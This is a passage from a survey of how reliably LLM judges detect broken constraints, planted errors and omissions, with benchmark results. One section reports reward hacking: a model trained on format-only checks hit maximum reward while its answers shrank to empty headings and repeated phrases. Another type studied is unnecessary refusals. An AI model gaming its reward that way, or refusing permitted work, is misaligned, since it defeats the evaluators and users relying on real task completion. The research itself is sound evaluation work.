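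Kendall's tau-b measures whether the judge's scores put the responses in the right order. It is 1 if every pair is in the right order, −1 if every pair is reversed, and around 0 if the scores carry no information about the order. For n pairs that the gold labels rank without ties, it is

τ_b = (n₊ − n₋) / √(n(n − t)),

where n₊ is the number of pairs in the right order, n₋ the number reversed, and t the number to which the judge gives equal scores. In the example, the gold labels rank four pairs. The judge gets three of them right and gives A and B the same score, so τ_b is 3/√(4 × 3), or 0.87.

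The table shows Wen and colleagues' results for judges with a checklist. The last row is calculated for a hypothetical judge that marks everything as followed.

| Judge | F1, followed | F1, broken | τ_b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 |
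| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.801 | 0.151 | 0.094 |
| Marks everything "followed" | about 0.85 | 0 | no ranking |

The responses follow 74.6% of their constraints, so a judge that marks every constraint as followed without checking is right about three times in four. Its F1 for followed constraints is 0.85 (2 × 0.746/1.746), and Qwen-3-32B scores no higher. Qwen-3-32B's F1 for broken constraints is less than half that of the human annotators, who had not made the gold labels.

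Gemini-3-Pro scores close to the annotators on followed constraints (0.909 against 0.923) but is further behind on ranking (0.609 against 0.755). Missed errors affect ranking more because the better response in a pair may differ from the worse one in a single constraint, and if the judge misses that error, the two responses tie.

Judges did worse without a checklist. When they compared whole responses in pairs, τ_b fell from 0.572 to 0.513 for Gemini-3-Flash and from 0.422 to 0.270 for GLM-4.6. The best reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, reached 0.133. If there are no ties, τ_b is twice the accuracy minus one, so the model ordered about 57% of pairs correctly. The same model judged 88.1% of LLMBar's adversarial pairs correctly, close to Gemini-3-Flash's 88.7%. It could thus reject most of those distractors but did little better than chance when two similar responses differed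 in the constraints they followed.

Part of the checklist's advantage comes from human annotators, who corrected every checklist before a judge saw it. A judge that writes its own criteria doesn't get those corrections. The advantage disappeared in a more practical test, in which judges picked the best of eight responses to each of 300 new instructions. Wen and colleagues tested 12 models both ways, and 8 of them picked better responses with pairwise comparison than with a checklist. The responses GPT-5-mini chose followed 85.7% of constraints with pairwise comparison and 83.8% with a checklist.

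Ties are a likely reason. A list of five constraints allows only six scores, so several of the eight responses can share the top score, and a checklist gives no way to choose among them. The choice of judge also made only a modest difference in this test. The responses chosen by the worst judge followed 79.6% of constraints, about six percentage points less than those chosen by the best.

### Which constraints are hard to judge

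Judges did best on numerical and format constraints, such as a set number of lines or output in the JSON data format. They did worst on style and on what Wen and colleagues call "situation", such as writing as Churchill near the end of the Second World War. The gap between judges and people was also widest on these constraints. Yes-or-no marking may suit such constraints poorly, because a response can sound more or less like Churchill.

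Conditional requirements were harder than simple ones. One instruction was to describe the *Mona Lisa* in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. The judge must work out which condition applies before checking the language. A judge that skipped that step could wrongly accept a fluent English description.

Rankings also became less accurate as the number of constraints grew. Some decline is expected even if a judge assesses each constraint equally well, because more constraints give it more chances to make a mistake. A judge that marks each constraint correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, marks all of them correctly 81% of the time when there are two and 59% when there are five.

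Responses from stronger models were harder to rank than those from weaker ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write better and more uniform responses, which leaves fewer differences to find. If so, a judge that works well on today's models may be less reliable on their successors.

System prompts seemed to make pairwise comparison harder still, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages, because about a fifth of the instructions with a system prompt come from a benchmark in which system and user prompts often contradict each other. In one such instruction, the system prompt requires a single sentence in double quotation marks, while the user asks why Algiers is the best place for a holiday and requests at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The gold label favors the response that follows the system prompt. GLM-4.6 chose the one that followed the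 user, on the grounds that the user's request was later and more specific.

On these instructions, GLM-4.6 scored −0.568, and only two of 16 judges scored above zero. The others followed a different rule about which constraint takes priority, more than they overlooked a constraint. Their prompt even included an instruction to choose the assistant that "follows the user's instructions better". Without these cases, GLM-4.6's score on system prompts would rise from 0.189 to about 0.38, slightly above its 0.359 on single requests without a system prompt.

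Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, had four judges mark whole checklists and kept only the criteria on which the judges disagreed. The judges then reconsidered those criteria, with reasons. If they now agreed, the item went into an easy set of 2,034. If they still disagreed but two further models gave the same answer, it went into a hard set of 1,452.

The results are given as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria and the share of unmet criteria that a judge identifies correctly. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%. On the hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, GPT-4o 56.0%, GPT-5.1 72.3% and Gemini-3-Pro 83.0%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 84.8%, but it was one of the two models that had settled the labels. People who checked 160 labels from both sets agreed with 85% of them, so differences among the top judges may partly reflect errors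 in the labels. The low scores are harder to dismiss, and one of them belongs to GPT-4o, which has been a common judge in tests of instruction following.

### Whether single verdicts are correct and stable

MCJudgeBench adds a third label, "partial", for constraints that a response meets in part. It has 141 instructions and 653 constraints, with responses from a small Qwen model. Human annotators labeled 555 of the constraints "yes", 65 "no" and 33 "partial". A judge that always answered "yes" would be right 85.0% of the time. Only three of the eleven judge set-ups that Lee and colleagues tested were more accurate, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 85.8%.

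Accuracy is a poor guide here for the same reason as before. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, gives the rare labels equal weight, so a judge that always answered "yes" would score only 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning had the highest macro-F1, 0.637, with an accuracy of 82.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without reasoning was more accurate, at 85.5%, but its macro-F1 was 0.518. Most judges marked "partial" constraints as "yes" more often than as "partial". These scores are rough because there are only 33 "partial" constraints, so a few verdicts can change the average noticeably.

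Some errors were too strict. GPT-5.2 with reasoning gave the wrong label to about 125 constraints, and only 98 had a correct label other than "yes", so it must have marked down at least 27 or so that the annotators considered satisfied. The boundary between labels is also partly a matter of convention. In the example with the missing letter, one of the two sentences complies, but the gold label is "no" because the constraint covers both.

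Lee and colleagues tested stability by asking for each verdict five times at a setting that allows random variation. The share of constraints whose label changed at least once ranged from 2.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning to 35.4% for the small Llama 3.2 3B. Changes that should not matter, such as reordering the constraints in the prompt, altered 3% to 11% of labels. These changes usually corrected about as many labels as they made wrong.

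Stability did not indicate accuracy, just as positional agreement did not. Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most stable judge, but its macro-F1 was 0.585. With reasoning, its macro-F1 rose to 0.603, but its share of unstable labels also rose, to 14.1%. Lee and colleagues ran four models with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four, but it made only Claude Sonnet 4.6 more stable on every measure.

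Voting can in principle average out random variation of this kind, but it cannot correct an error that a judge makes every time. In IF-RewardBench, a majority vote over five checklist verdicts raised GLM-4.6's τ_b from 0.422 to 0.484, and up to four more votes added nothing. Qwen-3-32B gained almost nothing from voting.

### Showing the judge only the relevant text

Some of these misses may happen because the judge looks in the wrong place. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) examined this with tasks in which a model drafts a document from an outline and most constraints apply to a single section. In an article on the Ice Hockey World Championships, for example, the history section must trace the event back to its first official tournament. An article that mentions that tournament only in a later section breaks the constraint, but a judge that reads the whole article could easily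 mark the constraint as met.

Human annotators labeled 305 constraint-response pairs and found 78 violations. In the usual set-up, the judge saw the full request, the complete document and the one constraint to check. Qwen2.5-32B accepted 279 of the pairs and Gemma-4-31B accepted 292.

In the second set-up, which Goldstein and colleagues call scoped, the judge saw only the text that the constraint governs. A short request replaced the original, giving the topic and section but leaving out the other constraints.

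| Judge | Text shown | Violations found (of 78) | Valid responses rejected (of 227) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | whole document | 4 | 22 | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | governed text | 49 | 96 | 59.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | whole document | 10 | 3 | 76.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | governed text | 33 | 6 | 83.3% |
| Accepts everything | any | 0 | 0 | 74.4% |

With scoping, Gemma found more than three times as many violations and wrongly rejected only three more responses. Qwen2.5-32B also found far more violations, but it rejected 42% of the valid responses, so its accuracy fell. Goldstein and colleagues report macro-F1, which rose for both models, and conclude that scoping makes the judge work. That fits Gemma, but Qwen2.5-32B mostly exchanged missed violations for wrong rejections. Its wrong rejections may look more common here than they would in ordinary use, because the sampling took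 its own verdicts into account and it had rejected nearly half the pairs.

Goldstein and colleagues attribute the improvement to the judge no longer having to find the relevant passage. Their test also removed the other constraints from the request, which may have helped too. How much of the surrounding text the judge sees seems to matter little, since showing the whole section instead of, for example, only the table that a constraint concerns changed macro-F1 by at most one point.

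Leniency also hides differences between the models under test. Let s be the share of valid responses that a judge accepts, and t the share of violations that it finds. A model that follows constraints with frequency p will then receive the score

q = ps + (1 − p)(1 − t),

so a difference between two models shrinks by a factor of s + t − 1, provided the judge treats both alike. For Gemma with whole documents, s is 0.987 and t is 0.128, and a true gap of ten percentage points would appear as about one. With scoping it would appear as about four.

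Scoping depends on knowing which text a constraint governs. The program that generated these tasks recorded this for every constraint, but ordinary requests don't include such a record. Some constraints, such as a consistent tone or a limit on total length, govern the whole response, so scoping can't cut any text. Even with scoping, Gemma missed 45 of the 78 violations. It gave scores from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a pass, and nobody had adjusted that threshold against human labels.

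### Leniency in other tasks and in newer judges

The same tendency appears outside written instructions. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) examined judges of feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of valid feedback but less than 25% of invalid feedback. In *OSReward* (2026), judges decided whether a model had completed a task on a computer. They wrongly accepted failures three times as often as they wrongly rejected successes, and the strongest judges did so about twice as often. The most common error was to accept an incomplete task, which resembles a response that omits one constraint. A few judges were strict instead, including GPT-5.2, which is consistent with its wrong rejections in MCJudgeBench.

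Newer judges still differ in how lenient they are. *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of research agents, had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash mark the same 9,874 checklist items. They agreed on 93% of them, but in 648 of the 715 disagreements Qwen passed an item that DeepSeek failed. Those 648 were 37% of all the items DeepSeek failed. There were no human labels, so DeepSeek may have been too strict or Qwen too lenient. The two judges still ranked the tested models in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.96, so the choice of judge mattered mainly for whether a particular item counted as a failure.

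### When the checklist leaves out the task

If a checklist omits the main task, a model trained on it can learn to write distractors that pass every check but fail that task. Goldstein and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on IFTrain, a public set of prompts whose reward comes from code that checks wording and format but not whether the response answers the prompt. By step 180 the reward had reached its maximum, while the median response to held-out prompts had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390 the median was 18 words, and some responses consisted of empty section headings or one phrase repeated at length.

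The same model did not collapse in this way when Goldstein and colleagues trained it on their own tasks, where an LLM judge also checks that each section has the required content. Its median response stayed between 389 and 533.5 words. The two sets of prompts also differ in topic and format, so content checks may not explain the whole difference. However, responses were also of normal length with a version of their tasks that used IFTrain's plainer prompt format.

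## Errors of fact, logic and scope planted in good answers

A response can follow every constraint in an instruction and still be wrong. The most direct way to test whether a judge would notice is to plant an error. Researchers take an answer they believe is sound, make one change that worsens it, and ask the judge to compare or score the two versions. The altered answers about Schrödinger's cat are a small example.

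### What a planted error controls

Answers from two different models usually differ in length, tone, detail and number of mistakes, so a judge may choose the correct answer on style alone. JudgeBench removes some of these differences by taking both answers from one model, but the kind of mistake still varies from pair to pair.

Researchers who plant an error in a good answer know the correct verdict and the kind of error, so they can measure a judge's accuracy on each kind separately. They can also lengthen or polish the answer without changing the error and see whether the verdict changes.

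A planted change may be harmless, so someone has to check it, and planted errors may not resemble those that models make unprompted. A pair of answers that differs in only one place can also be too easy. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RankJudge* that a judge can find the difference by comparing the two texts, without assessing either as a whole.

### Four kinds of error in JudgEREVA-Standard

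Li and colleagues built a test called JudgEREVA-Standard to measure judges on each kind of error separately. Its 2,092 items start from questions with known answers in medicine, law, science, mathematics, logic and general knowledge. When the known answer was only a multiple-choice option, GPT-4o expanded it into an explanation of three to five sentences. GPT-4o then wrote a flawed version of each answer containing one of four kinds of error, with 523 items for each kind.

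Suppose someone asks whether an adult can take ibuprofen for a headache. A sound answer might be: "Ibuprofen usually relieves a tension headache, because it reduces the body's production of prostaglandins, which contribute to pain. People with a stomach ulcer should not take it."

| Planted error | What changes | Flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | A plausible but unsupported claim appears | "It also binds to opioid receptors." |
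| Reversed logic | One logical relation, such as cause and effect, is the wrong way round | "The body produces fewer prostaglandins because the headache eases." |
| Overclaim | A hedge disappears | "Ibuprofen always relieves a tension headache." |
| Omission | An essential condition disappears | No sentence about stomach ulcers |

The last two are errors of scope. The omission differs from the other three in that every remaining sentence is true.

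A separate GPT-4o call rated the subtlety of each flawed answer from 1 to 5, where 5 means that finding the error takes expert knowledge. A rating below 4 triggered a new attempt, up to three times. For 431 items no attempt reached 4, and Li and colleagues kept these after one of them checked that each contained the intended error. Of these, 254 were omissions, almost half of all the omission items, which suggests that omissions were often fairly easy to spot by GPT-4o's rating.

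### Accuracy by kind of error

Seven judges compared the answers in both orders. They were prompted to choose the better answer overall, the one that was "more accurate, complete, and reliable", so completeness was part of the task. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the full set, then on a harder subset of 139 items.

| Judge | Invented fact | Reversed logic | Overclaim | Omission | Hard: all | Hard: invented fact | Hard: omission |
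|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97 | 99 | 99 | 86 | 76.3 | 80.8 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 98 | 96 | 92 | 72.3 | 71.8 | 38.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 99 | 99 | 94 | 71.2 | 66.7 | 38.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94 | 97 | 99 | 93 | 70.1 | 76.9 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81 | 93 | 97 | 95 | 68.3 | 56.4 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 95 | 97 | 94 | 59.7 | 42.3 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67 | 88 | 94 | 95 | 51.1 | 26.9 | 51.7 |

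On the full set, 23 of the 28 scores are above 90%, which leaves little room to tell the judges apart, so Li and colleagues made two harder subsets. The first contains the 245 items on which at least one of the seven judges erred when the sound answer came first. This subset has the same weakness as adversarial filtering in LLMBar, because its items were selected based on the judges' mistakes. GPT-4o-mini made many of those mistakes, and its accuracy on the invented facts in this subset is 12.5%.

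The 139 items in the table do not have this problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro made them from a sample of the full set, without reference to the judges' errors. It added a minor flaw to the sound answer and one or two true statements to the flawed one, so that neither looked perfect.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest overall score on these items, 76.3%, but scores only 36.7% on omissions. Llama-3.3-70B scores 68.3% overall and 56.7% on omissions. Without the omissions, Sonnet would score about 87% and Llama about 72%, so the choice between them depends on which errors matter for a given use. Li and colleagues give legal and policy review as settings where a missing qualification matters.

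Guessing would give 50%, so Llama's 56.7% is weak evidence that it detects omissions. There are only 30 omission items, and the 95% confidence intervals run from 23% to 52% for Sonnet and from 42% to 72% for Llama. It is more notable that five of the seven judges scored between 33% and 39%, although a few badly made pairs could have lowered all five scores.

The added flaw may explain why these scores are below chance. A judge that overlooks the missing condition compares an answer that has a small mistake with one that has extra true information, so it may prefer the second, especially if it is good at finding stated mistakes. The gold label is also correct only if the missing condition matters more than the minor flaw, which may be debatable in some pairs.

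On the full set, where the sound answer had no added flaw, Sonnet's 86% accuracy on omissions corresponds to about 146 wrong verdicts out of 1,046. The first hard subset includes only 39 of the 523 omission items, so no more than 39 misled any judge when the complete answer came first. More than 100 of Sonnet's errors must therefore have come when the complete answer was second, which suggests that Sonnet often saw little difference between the two answers and chose the first.

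### Why weaker judges did better on omissions

In the full set, GPT-4o-mini was right on 95% of the omissions but only 67% of the invented facts, so not all judges overlook omissions. The seven judges' ranking on omissions was nearly the reverse of their ranking on invented facts (correlation −0.86).

A preference for fuller answers could produce this reversal. An invented fact tends to make the flawed answer more detailed, while an omission makes it shorter. A judge that favors detail would then pick the flawed answer when a fact is invented and the sound answer when something is omitted, without detecting either error.

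The length condition in JudgEREVA-Standard fits this explanation. GPT-4o expanded each flawed answer to about twice its length, kept the error, and left the sound answer unchanged. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly on both the plain and the padded version of 51.0% of items, compared with 62.0% for GPT-4o, 64.0% for Llama and 92.9% for Sonnet. The three judges most affected by padding were also the three with the lowest accuracy on invented facts. However, because GPT-4o padded only the flawed answers, a judge that simply disliked long answers would also have looked robust.

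Style had much less effect. In the style condition, GPT-4o rewrote the text in a more formal and authoritative tone and kept its length within 20% of the original. GPT-4o-mini judged both the original and the rewritten version correctly on 82.8% of items, the lowest share of any judge, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 96.0%, the highest.

The hard subset gives some further support. Its flawed answers gained one or two true statements, which would partly offset the length lost through an omission. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on omissions fell from 95% to 51.7%, although the flaw added to the sound answer probably contributed to the fall. Li and colleagues did not compare complete answers with answers of exactly the same length that had an omission, a comparison that would settle the question.

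### How far the scores depend on the author of the errors

GPT-4o wrote the planted errors and was also one of the seven judges, but this gave it no visible advantage, as it ranked sixth overall. To test whether it mattered in other ways which model wrote the errors, Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed answers for 200 of the items, 50 for each kind of error. They kept the questions, the sound answers and the subtlety check the same.

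Every judge did worse on every kind of new error. Scores fell by an average of 17.8 percentage points, and the drop on invented facts ranged from 22 points for Sonnet to 40 for Llama. A score of 81% or 97% on invented facts therefore measures how well a judge catches GPT-4o's inventions, and those of a stronger author can be much harder to catch.

The subtlety ratings did not predict this. GPT-4o rated the new errors at 3.88 on average and the old ones at 3.82. Within the original set, the ratings were only weakly related to how often the judges were right. The rank correlation was −0.115, so subtlety accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in rank. The correlation is weak partly because the check had already removed many obvious errors and the judges were nearly always right, so neither quantity varied much. Even so, a high rating does not mean an item is hard. Leaving out all 431 items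 that never reached a rating of 4 changed no score by more than 2.4 points.

The judges' ranking was more stable than their scores. Their order was the same on both versions of the 200 items for invented facts, and similar for reversed logic (correlation 0.91) and overclaims (0.84). The correlation for omissions was only 0.25, but the judges scored within ten points of one another on the new errors, so small differences could reorder them. Sonnet was again last on omissions, and GPT-4o-mini tied for first.

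### An earlier test of 22 kinds of flaw

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, had used the same method on a wider range of flaws. Their test, FBI, has 1,884 answers that each contain one of 22 kinds of flaw, and 516 with harmless changes such as a paraphrase. The flaws include spelling mistakes, wrong formulas, negated facts and ignored formatting instructions. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the original answers and altered them. Students checked the alterations and accepted a flaw only if it deserved a lower score.

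The judges worked in three ways, each with its own definition of a miss. When they scored each answer alone, a miss was a flawed answer that lost no points. When they compared a flawed answer with the original, a miss was any result other than choosing the original in both orders, including a tie. When they had the original as a reference answer, a miss was a flawed answer that received full marks. The table gives the percentage of flaws that GPT-4-Turbo missed. The last column gives the percentage of harmless changes that it correctly treated as harmless.

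| Set-up | Long-form writing | Facts | Following instructions | Reasoning | Harmless changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, general prompt | 57 | 54 | 57 | 25 | 71 |
| Alone, rubric for one quality | 86 | 76 | 77 | 37 | 97 |
| In pairs, rules for one quality | 64 | 42 | 61 | 32 | 72 |
| With a reference answer | 26 | 11 | 49 | 4 | 63 |

Errors of reasoning, such as a wrong calculation, were the easiest to detect in every set-up. When GPT-4-Turbo scored answers alone, it missed most of the other flaws. Adding a rubric increased the misses but also raised the share of harmless changes accepted from 71% to 97%, because the judge changed its score less often for flaws and harmless changes alike. One likely cause is that the rubric allowed only scores from 1 to 3, which left little room for a small deduction. A scale from 1 to 5 helped slightly.

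A reference answer helped most, but the measure exaggerates the benefit because a judge that rarely gives full marks will seem to detect nearly every flaw. With a reference, Llama-3-70B gave full marks to only 1% of the answers with factual flaws, but also to only 13% of the answers with harmless changes. GPT-4-Turbo gave full marks to 11% of the answers with factual flaws and 63% of those with harmless changes, so it did distinguish between them.

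### Missing facts in the earlier test

One category in FBI removes a fact that is critical to the answer. GPT-4-Turbo missed 64% to 99% of the 69 removed facts when it scored answers one at a time, depending on the prompt, and 65% to 93% when it compared them in pairs. Even with a reference answer, it gave full marks to 52% of the answers with a missing fact, compared with 0% to 9% for the other factual flaws.

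The worst result in pairs, 93%, came from a prompt that told the judge to look for fabricated content. On 58 of the 69 pairs, GPT-4-Turbo called the two answers equally good in both orders. Removing a fact doesn't fabricate anything, so a tie was a reasonable response to that prompt. For the same reason, judges told to look for hallucinations will probably miss omissions.

GPT-4-Turbo also had great difficulty with changes of order, which, like omissions, can leave every sentence true. When comparing answers in pairs, it missed at least 97% of errors in chronology or logical flow and at least 90% of cases where the answer ignored a sequence the instruction had asked for.

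However, a false premise could be just as hard to detect. In one category, the flawed answer made a wrong assumption about the instruction, and GPT-4-Turbo missed at least 93% of these errors when comparing answers in pairs. With the most detailed prompt, it preferred the flawed answer in both orders on 65 of 81 pairs. Some of the assumptions may have made the answer more specific and therefore more attractive, as a distractor would be.

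Llama-3-70B was again an exception, catching omissions more often than other factual flaws. When it scored answers one at a time, it took points off for 18 of 67 removed facts (27%) and 40 of 376 other factual flaws (11%). When it compared pairs, it chose the original over the flawed version in 39% of cases with a removed fact and 29% of cases with another factual flaw. Its detection rates were low, but the pattern resembles that of the later Llama model in JudgEREVA-Standard. Both results are consistent with a preference for fuller answers.

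### Why a missing qualification is hard to see

A judge can find an invented fact by checking each sentence against its own knowledge. An omission leaves no sentence to check, so the judge has to work out what a complete answer would contain, notice what is missing, and decide that it matters. In the ibuprofen example, a judge that scores the flawed answer alone would have to consider stomach ulcers without any cue from the text.

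The explanations that GPT-4-Turbo gave with its scores in FBI indicate that it mainly failed to detect the errors. Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo search the explanations for mentions of errors that had not affected the score. It found mentions for none of the 44 missing facts and for 21 of the 216 missed flaws in the other factual categories. GPT-4-Turbo had apparently failed to detect the missing facts, rather than detecting them and treating them as minor. GPT-3.5-Turbo was weak at reading comprehension by current standards, so it may have overlooked some mentions.

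An omission should be easier to notice in a pair, because the other answer contains the missing condition. The judge could still regard that condition as optional. On many omission pairs Sonnet chose whichever answer came first, which fits that possibility. A reference answer helps detect an omission only if the judge looks for each point of the reference in the response. If the judge instead looks for each sentence of the response in the reference, it will find support for all of them and miss the omission.

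Whether an omission is an error also depends on the reader, while an invented fact is false for everyone. Someone without an ulcer loses nothing if an answer leaves out the warning about ulcers, and a short answer is sometimes better than a complete one. Some disagreement over omissions may therefore be legitimate, which is another reason to treat scores on 30 items with caution.

### Flaws in a single turn of a conversation

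Tang and colleagues tested whether similar differences appear in longer conversations. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations between a user and an assistant, each pair based on the same machine-learning papers, biomedical texts or company reports. In one conversation of each pair, the assistant makes one mistake in a single turn. GPT-5.5 wrote the two conversations separately so that judges could not simply compare the texts, but it put both assistants under the same kind of pressure. If one assistant invents an answer that is not in the source, the other is also asked a question the source does not answer, but says so.

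The judge must name the better conversation, the turn with the flaw, and the type of flaw, out of seven. It gets credit only if all three are right. Tang and colleagues then gave each judge a rating r and each pair a difficulty d, so that

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400)).

A judge whose rating equals the pair's difficulty has a 50% chance of being fully correct. The 21 judges' ratings range from 762 for gpt-oss-20b to 1959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

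The hardest type was failing to ask for clarification, where the assistant picks one reading of an ambiguous question and answers it confidently. Its median difficulty was 1525. Disorganised answers, which contain the right facts but bury the main point, came next at 1475. Invented answers and unnecessary refusals were the easiest, both at 849. The formula gives Claude Opus 4.7, rated 1510, a 48% chance of being right on a typical failure to clarify and a 98% chance on a typical invented answer.

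This broadly matches the earlier tests. A missing clarification is an omission, and a disorganised answer may contain no false sentences. Invented answers were easy to judge, whereas the weaker judges had trouble with invented facts in JudgEREVA-Standard. Tang and colleagues attribute this ease to the source documents, which let judges check inventions directly. In JudgEREVA-Standard, the judges had no such document and had to rely on their own knowledge.

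Some of the difficulty of missing clarifications probably comes from bad labels. Tang and colleagues checked a random 120 of the 703 pairs by hand and found 17 that were ambiguous or wrong, including 11 from the missing-clarification category. If the sample had the same mix as the full set, about 23 of the checked pairs were in that category, so nearly half of those had a problem. Whether a question is ambiguous enough to need clarification is often a matter of opinion. The median for disorganised answers is also less reliable than it appears, because an automatic check rejected most of them and left only 30 in the final set.

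The judges' ranking also depended on which model wrote the conversations. When Opus 4.7 wrote a second set of pairs, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh place and Opus rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges kept almost the same order. GPT-4o had gained no such advantage from writing the errors in JudgEREVA-Standard, so researchers need to check for this effect in each test.

### Cultural errors that nobody planted

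All of these tests rely on errors that a model wrote on request, whereas *JuICE* (2026) examines errors that models made unasked. Three models wrote 1,050 stories, lists of ideas and pieces of advice for readers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two native speakers and two LLM judges marked cultural or language errors in each response. The data kept only the 7,470 marks that were accepted by all the native speakers who checked them.

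One Indonesian story presents the scent of jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although local readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. The detail does not fit, even though no fact in the story is wrong. Another category, missing cultural context, covers responses that omit something a local reader would consider essential.

Judges then had to mark the errors themselves. A mark counted as correct if the words it shared with a mark in the data made up at least 20% of all the words the two marks covered. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an F1 of 0.51, and GPT-5.5 reached 0.50. Among the six judges with the highest F1, recall was between 0.38 and 0.69 for factual inaccuracies about a culture but only between 0.19 and 0.31 for missing context.

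The gap is in the same direction as FBI's for missing facts, but marking words is an awkward way to test for omissions because missing text has no location. A second test in *JuICE* asked only whether a given sentence contained an error. Recall was still lowest for missing context, at 0.10 to 0.31, compared with 0.25 to 0.60 for inaccuracies. The second test only partly solves the location problem, since someone still has to decide which sentence an omission belongs to. The categories are also approximate. Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned most of them, and its agreement with people was moderate, with a kappa of 0.56 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement between two people was similar, at 0.59.

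Giving the judge, Gemma-4-31B, definitions and examples of each kind of error raised its recall from 0.34 to 0.39 but lowered its precision from 0.60 to 0.52. Recall rose more for errors that require interpretation, such as missing context, than for plain mistakes of fact or language. When the examples covered only plain mistakes, recall fell in four of the five categories that require interpretation.

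## How far a judge's own ability to answer limits it

A judge that can't explain how ibuprofen works has no basis for rejecting a response that claims the drug binds to opioid receptors. Perhaps judges miss most errors because they can't answer the questions correctly themselves. If so, a judge should do well on questions it can answer and little better than chance on the rest.

### How JudgeBench makes pairs from exam questions

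Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench on the idea that if a model answers a question inconsistently, it will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They took difficult questions with checkable answers and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong, and for each remaining question they paired a right response with a wrong one. Each wrong response therefore contains a mistake that a strong model made on its own rather than a planted one.

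Of the 350 pairs, 154 test knowledge with college-level multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and law. Another 98 test reasoning with logic puzzles, 56 test maths with problems from competitions, and 42 test coding with problems from programming contests.

One question asks for the capacity of a noisy channel, the most information it can carry reliably. The noise has power 1, and the output, which is signal plus noise, has power 2. The capacity is

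C = ½ log₂(1 + S/N),

where S is the power of the signal and N that of the noise. The signal has power 2 − 1 = 1, so the capacity is 0.5 bits. The wrong response uses the same formula but enters the output power as S, and gets 0.79 bits. Both read like competent solutions, and a judge can separate them only by noticing which power the question limits.

Tan and colleagues labeled each response by its final answer, which an automatic checker and GPT-4o-mini each compared with the known solution. They discarded responses on which the two disagreed. A response that reaches the right option through bad reasoning is therefore labeled correct.

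### Scores on JudgeBench

The table gives the original results in percent, scored with JudgeBench's slightly lenient form of both-orders accuracy. Except where noted, the judge was prompted to give its own answer to the question before comparing the responses.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 44.2 | 48.0 | 66.1 | 61.9 | 50.9 |
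| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 70.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |
| Skywork reward model, 27B (score only) | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |

Independent guesses would be right in both orders only 25% of the time, although Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's 50.9% as no better than guessing. The choice of measure also affects their comparison of judges with reward models. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork judge was right in both orders on 53.4% of pairs and changed its choice on 18.9%, so its average accuracy across the two orders was 62.9%. A Skywork reward model of the same size scored 62.3%. It looks nine points better than the judge in the published results only because its scores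 cannot change with the order.

Some low scores had little to do with knowledge. PandaLM, an older judge trained for the task, scored 13.1%, largely because it declared a tie in 479 of its 700 verdicts.

The two rows for o3-mini are more informative because they show the same model with less and more time to work before its verdict. High effort added 20 points on reasoning and 17 on coding but fewer than 5 on knowledge. A judge can solve a logic puzzle if it works for long enough, but extra working doesn't supply a fact it never learned. Reward models don't write out any working, and four of the five that Tan and colleagues tested scored exactly 50% on coding.

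In October 2026, Li and colleagues published new scores for seven judges as part of their work profiling judges by condition. The last two columns give average accuracy on two of the categories.

| Judge | Both-orders accuracy, all pairs | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8 | 84.8 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.6 | 77.6 | 92.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 74.5 |
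| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.4 | 73.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4o | 51.1 | 60.7 | 62.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36.8 | 61.5 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.7 | 60.7 | 52.0 |

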